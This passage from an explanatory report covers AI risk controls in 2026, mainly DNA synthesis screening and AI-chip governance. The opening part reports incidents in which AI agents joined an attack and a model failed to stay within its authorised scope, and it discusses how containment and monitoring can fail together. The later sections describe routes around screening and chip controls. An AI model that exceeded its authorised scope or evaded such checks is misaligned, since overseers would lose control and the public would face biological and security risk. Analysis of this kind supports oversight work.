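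METR's figures imply that 58% of the agents took part in the attack. That share comes from a single incident, investigated because it had gone wrong. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so their decisions were not independent. It would be a mistake to count 700 separate failures or to expect the same share in another evaluation.

Waymo's crash data are more informative than its closed-lane reports because the company publishes how many miles its cars have driven, but not how many lane closures they passed correctly. A developer of software agents could publish how many times its agents ran, how many attempts at prohibited actions its barriers blocked and how many got through.

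### What developers changed

The companies first responded to the breaches by stopping the work that had produced them. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the failure of 20 September, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and use involving tools for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

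These pauses resemble Waymo's withdrawal from freeways. An agent that is not running cannot break into anything, so a pause works even if no one has found the gap. But a pause also stops the agent's useful work, and the company has to replace it with a less drastic measure before that work can resume.

OpenAI later shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company treated this weakness in trained restraint as a reason to withhold the model, instead of relying on external barriers to compensate.

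In September OpenAI also proposed that developers' safety cases should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring together. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Alignment training is meant to make an agent less likely to attempt harm, and containment is meant to block the attempts it still makes. If an attempt gets through, monitoring is meant to detect it in time for someone to intervene.

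Suppose an agent attempts something forbidden in 1 of every 1,000 runs, containment misses 1 attempt in 100, and monitoring misses 1 in 10. If the chances are independent, the number of runs in which an attempt gets past both is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in a million.

A developer that carried out 10 million runs a year should still expect about ten such cases. The failures are unlikely to be independent, because an attempt unusual enough to get through containment may be harder for monitoring to recognise. If monitoring missed half of the attempts that got through, the rate would rise to 1 in 200,000 runs, or about 50 cases a year. A safety case that covers all three therefore needs evidence about how they fail together, which separate tests of each cannot provide.

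Someone also has to check that evidence. In September Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. If the evaluators had access to the full logs, they could count the blocked attempts that are missing from incident reports.

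## Control of physical inputs: gene synthesis and AI chips

Outside evaluators can check only the developers that give them access. Someone who wants an AI system's help with a biological weapon can look for a model from a less careful developer, or download one and remove its safety training. Regulators who cannot control every model can instead try to control a material that the person will need whichever model they use. For biological weapons, the leading candidate is custom-made DNA. Governments have also tried to limit who can train powerful AI systems by controlling the specialised chips used for training. Either control prevents its outcome only if the input is a chokepoint, meaning that every way of reaching the outcome requires it.

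### How DNA makers screen orders

Gene synthesis is the manufacture of DNA to order. A laboratory sends a company a sequence as text, and the company makes the DNA and ships it back. Researchers use the service to develop vaccines and medicines, among other things. It also lets a person get part of a virus without first obtaining the virus.

Gammack describes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* how companies like his check DNA orders. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the company looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A match does not prove bad intent, because vaccine developers also need pieces of dangerous viruses.

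This screening is external software enforcement backed by human judgement, so it fails if the software misses a dangerous sequence or the staff misjudge the customer. But a refusal has a physical effect because the customer doesn't get the molecule and still has only a text file. The check also works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a well-guarded AI model, an unguarded one or a textbook. An AI model could still help a customer get past the check by helping them write a convincing account of a fake research project.

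The case for controlling DNA gets stronger as AI makes expertise easier to obtain. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide written by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and published by the American think tank IFP, describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work for eight weeks. Language models from mid-2025 did not substantially help them with the full set of tasks needed to build a virus. But the novices with access to a model did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks, and models have improved since.

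Sentinel Bio's staff and research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA. By contrast, someone who cannot get a particular laboratory animal can choose a pathogen that does not require that animal. An order for DNA also gives some indication of its purpose, unlike an order for pipettes.

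The same guide also names live pathogens as a comparably important chokepoint. Somebody who already has a live sample can modify it without ordering a whole genome. Screening DNA orders therefore blocks every route to a dangerous pathogen only if live samples are also controlled and all the DNA comes from companies that screen.

### AI-designed proteins that the software missed

Screening software mostly looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, so it could miss a protein whose sequence has been changed but which still does the same harm. In October 2025 the journal *Science* published a study of this problem by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the work, they used openly available AI protein-design software to design altered versions of harmful proteins, and tested whether screening tools would still recognise them.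 heise online's *Study* reports that they designed more than 75,000 variants and tested four screening systems. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

Some of the tools could not detect the altered sequences reliably, and their developers updated them during the project. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the updated tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer measures rated as more likely to keep working like the original. The tools therefore still missed about 3% of these variants, which are the ones that matter most if the computer measures are right.

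A laboratory study with harmless proteins has since tested whether such altered proteins work, and IFP reports that they did not reliably keep their function. This is reassuring about the design software of the time, because an altered sequence that gets past the screen is of no use to an attacker if the protein doesn't work.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, gave the updated software a harder test. Two of the four screening tools did well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The researchers conclude that the software is effective against widely used protein design tools, but would fail if future design tools could produce working proteins with very little resemblance to natural ones. Screening would then have to predict what a sequence does, and no system for this is ready for use yet.

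By November 2026, Monrad and colleagues had warned in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents' abilities may already make many screening procedures inadequate without further updates. If a screen blocks orders that resemble known hazards, the nearest unblocked strategy is to order something equally harmful that looks different.

### Companies that do not screen

An updated screening tool has no effect at a company that doesn't use one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, has estimated that members of a voluntary screening consortium hold about 80% of the world market, so roughly one order in five probably goes unscreened. A malicious buyer's chance of avoiding screening may be higher, because they can choose a small company with few other customers. IFP reports that several studies, most of them unpublished for security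 reasons, found that a determined buyer could obtain hazardous sequences from companies that screened badly or not at all.

Gene synthesis companies have little commercial reason to screen orders. Gammack points out that a careful company sometimes has to turn away a paying customer, who may then buy from a competitor that skips the check. No known biological weapon has involved synthetic DNA, so each company also sees little risk in its own orders.

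Sentinel Bio's staff modelled how much protection partial screening gives. A simplified version shows what matters. Suppose 80% of companies screen, they catch 90% of dangerous orders, and a buyer chooses a company at random. The chance that the company refuses the order is

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72,

so the first attempt succeeds 28% of the time. If the buyer can keep trying, five attempts raise the chance of success to 81%. But if half of all refusals end with the buyer under arrest or giving up, the overall chance of success is

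0.28 / (1 − 0.72 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44.

Reporting a suspicious order to the police matters nearly as much as refusing it. Patchy screening achieves almost nothing in the model in IFP's guide, because a first attempt to order dangerous DNA would succeed 82% of the time if only 20% of gene synthesis companies screened orders. The guide sets a target of more than 80% of companies screening by 2030.

The calculation assumes the buyer cannot tell which companies screen. A buyer who can tell will go straight to one that does not. The guide therefore recommends keeping buyers uncertain, and compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police recover stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had one.

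The comparison is weaker than it looks because someone who wants a dangerous sequence may need to succeed only once. A thief who steals 100 cars, 2% of which have a transmitter, has an 87% chance of taking at least one that leads the police to him. Deterring such a buyer through uncertainty would therefore take much higher coverage than deterring a repeat offender, which fits the guide's finding that screening at 10% or 20% of companies would add little.

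### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. No outside company sees the individual sequences, so the machine has to screen them itself or get approval from a screening service before each job. This screening is a software interlock, and a person who wants to bypass it may own the machine and have private access to it for years.

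Few laboratories have their own DNA synthesizers yet, and most DNA still arrives by mail. But the machines can print increasingly long sequences, and IFP's guide estimates that working with manufacturers now would be far easier than altering thousands of machines later. Monrad and colleagues found no one working on the problem full-time.

Short pieces of DNA are another weak point. Up to five times as many companies sell them as sell whole genes, by IFP's count, and it is harder to tell what a short piece is for. Monrad and colleagues report that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because methods of joining short pieces have improved. Researchers are extending the screens to shorter pieces, but companies would also have to share information about orders, which competitors may be reluctant to do.

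### Screening rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening, 15 months after its deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA synthesizers from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen all but the shortest orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

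A certified benchtop gene synthesis machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. NIST will also test the suppliers, which could vouch for themselves under the previous (2024) framework. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Private laboratories and individuals who take no federal money can still buy from anyone. Certification could help a malicious buyer find a supplier that doesn't screen, because customers have to know which suppliers are certified, and the others are less likely to screen. A law that covered every supplier would mostly remove this problem. Two bills in Congress aim to close the gap. One would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis companies to screen, according to National Law Review's *Senate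 Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make DNA signed an open letter in favour of such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

Britain and the European Union have no binding requirement in force either, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, October 2026). Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027.

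China has no national rule, although it has a third of the world's gene-length providers by IFP's count. Some of its largest companies belong to the voluntary consortium. American rules can influence foreign suppliers that want American customers. IFP's guide mentions a German company that adopted a screening tool because its customers wanted to stay eligible for American research grants.

### What an AI chip could check

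Unlike an order for DNA, which describes the product, an order for AI chips does not show what model someone will train on them. The same chips can train a system that finds medicines or one that finds security flaws in other people's computers. The chips also run for years after the sale, and the seller does not know what they are used for. Researchers have therefore proposed building mechanisms into the chips that report or limit how people use them.

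Location verification would tell the seller or a government where a chip is. In one version, a computer at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300,000 kilometres a second, so if the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 kilometres.

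The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but the laws of nature prevent them from making it seem nearer unless someone has copied the key into another device. The check only shows that a chip may have moved, and the chip keeps working wherever it is.

Offline licensing would go further by requiring each chip to have a signed digital licence for a certain amount of computing. The chip would check the signature and track its own usage without an internet connection, and it would stop working when the licence ran out. A smuggled chip would become useless after perhaps three months unless someone renewed its licence.

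A limit on connections, which researchers call a "fixed set", would let each chip exchange data at high speed only with certain other chips. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If each chip had fast connections to only 63 others, a buyer could still run many useful programs on a group of 64, but could not easily combine hundreds of groups into one large machine.

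*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report that ARIA commissioned, proposes a more general device called a FlexHEG. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as a small supervising processor sealed with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof box. The processor would monitor the chip's instructions and data transfers and enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on the total computing in a training run. It could also prove to an outsider, without revealing the owner's data, that the chip had followed the rules. The device is closely related to Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-checking hardware, but a rule about the amount of computing is much easier to define than a rule against harm.

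The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), considers changes to hardware, firmware (the basic software that controls a device) and ordinary software. Software changes could apply to chips already sold, but an owner could remove them more easily. New hardware would be harder to defeat but would not affect chips already in data centres.

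Of these mechanisms, only location tracking is available to customers now. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has software called Fleet Intelligence that can track where its processors are. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls FlexHEG "conceptual" and treats offline licensing and fixed sets as measures still to pursue. None of these three has a record of use against owners who want to defeat it.

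### The Chip Security Act

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the Chip Security Act is meant to stop smugglers from evading these controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version required companies to check for diversion and report it, but did not require them to install location tracking or a remote shut-off. Companies could count some existing security practices towards compliance.

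Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to put the act into the final version of the annual defence bill. The act was not yet law, although Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. It would have the Commerce Department require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion. The word "or" gives the department wide discretion. A company might satisfy the inventory option by counting the chips in a warehouse, without changing the chips themselves.

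An industry group that includes Nvidia objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia has said that it complies strictly with export rules and did not know of a scheme to divert servers made by Super Micro. Bill Huizenga, the congressman who sponsored the act, replied that companies may say they were unaware of smuggling, but the problem of diversion remains. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every exported chip to carry a tag showing its destination country.

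Around the time the act cleared its last committee, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to adopt Fleet Intelligence, so that the US government could audit where the processors were. Nvidia would find it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible while selling tracking software. The claim that tracking is untested still has some force, because software that works for a cooperative customer may not work when a smuggler controls the computer it runs on.

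A different worry with a remote shut-off is that anyone who stole the means to send the signal could switch off other people's chips, including those that a hospital or a power company depends on. The sponsors avoided this risk by not requiring a remote shut-off.

### Five routes around the chips

The table compares two ways a government might try to stop a foreign developer from training a model above some level of ability. One is location verification. The other, which is more ambitious, is designing every advanced chip not to take part in a training run above a fixed amount of computing.

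| Route | Location verification | Computing limit on every chip |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggle chips into the country | Can detect it | Closed, if nobody can disable the limit |
| Rent chips in another country | Open | Closed, if nobody can disable the limit |
| Spread training over many sites | Open, if the sites are permitted | Closed only if chips add up work across sites |
| Copy from a stronger model | Open | Open, if the copying needs little computing |
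| Use more efficient algorithms | Open | Open |

AI chip smuggling is already a large business. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors charged three people in March with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. A senator's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. These are allegations and estimates, but even a fraction of that trade would supply enough chips for a large training run.

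A developer in China can also rent chips in another country's data centre and run its program there. Every chip will pass its location check because none has moved. The Commerce Department took a first step against this in November 2026 with a rule on Chinese companies' access to large clusters of chips. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure in the defence bill, would add more restrictions. Enforcing them requires knowing who the customer really is, so chip rental companies need the same kind of customer identity check as DNA sellers.

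Splitting a training run over many sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results after every small step, and long-distance connections are slow. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps, for example 500, before exchanging results. These methods also weaken a fixed set, which relies on slow connections between groups of chips to keep them from being combined.

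Developers can copy from a stronger model by training a new model on its answers, which they call distillation. The stronger model's developer has already done much of the computing needed to discover what good answers look like. Limiting the copier's chips does not undo that work, so the governor also has to control access to the stronger model. That is difficult when millions of legitimate users receive its answers.

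### What a fixed limit permits after three years

More efficient algorithms leave the limit intact but change what it permits. If developers need a third as much computing each year to get the same result, then after three years a fixed limit permits what once took

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much.

To keep the same level of ability out of reach, the government would have to divide its limit by 27, for example from 10²⁶ calculations to about 3.7 × 10²⁴. Each reduction would apply the limit to more developers, including companies and universities whose work had not raised concern before.

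The rate of improvement is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months per halving corresponds to between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. After three years, a fixed limit on computing would therefore allow performance that had originally needed between 6 and about 150 times as much computing as the limit permits. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold a year, or 64-fold over three years. Neither figure measures progress in 2026.

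Better algorithms reduce the computing an AI system needs, and how much this weakens a limit on chips depends on the prohibited outcome. A limit can still keep a rival behind, because developers with more chips can use the better algorithms too. But it can only delay people outside a small group who want to build a system with a particular ability, such as helping to make a weapon, because the computing needed to reach that ability keeps falling.

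### How the two inputs compare

Synthetic DNA is closer to a chokepoint than AI chips are, because it has fewer substitutes. Someone who can't buy it has to find a live pathogen or a way to make the DNA themselves. A developer without the best chips can use more of the weaker ones, rent computing power, copy an existing model, or wait for better algorithms. Chips are a chokepoint for training the largest models with current methods, but less so for the spread of dangerous abilities.

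The small number of suppliers makes chips easier to control, at least before they are sold. A few companies design the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on manufacturing equipment from a handful of others, such as the Dutch company ASML. The Match Act, a third measure in the defence bill, would restrict that equipment.

Gene synthesis has roughly 200 suppliers. IFP's guide calls the supply concentrated because about 70% of them are in the United States, China and the EU, while AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) calls the market competitive and fragmented. Both can be right, since three jurisdictions could regulate most of the suppliers but no single company's refusal would stop a buyer. DNA makers have the advantage of seeing each new order, whereas a chip maker has to rely on whatever it built into the chip.

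The routes around both controls are changing, but developers can update screening software faster than chip hardware. The developers of the screening tools updated them during Wittmann's project, and companies can install the new software without replacing their machines. Benchtop machines will be harder to update if their owners do not cooperate. Developers can change a rule built into a chip's hardware only in the next generation of chips, and the old ones may run for years. FlexHEG's supervisor would help if people could safely change its rules after sale, but the authority to change them would then need as much protection as the chip.

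Controls on DNA also burden legitimate users less than controls on chips. Most customers want nothing that resembles a pathogen, so a good screen delays few of them. IFP's guide cites a study in which AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate as a human reviewer and cost $1.18 per customer instead of $14.04. A typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210. The guide also cites British research that puts the benefit of mandatory screening at £3.50 for every £1 spent, although any such estimate depends heavily on the assumed likelihood of a man-made pandemic.

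Chip controls are less able to separate harmful work from useful work. An export ban keeps chips from Chinese hospitals as well as Chinese weapons laboratories, and a limit on connections between chips stops every large training run, whatever its purpose. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October. Location verification burdens legitimate users much less, because a chip in a permitted location keeps all its functions, but it blocks only one of the five routes.
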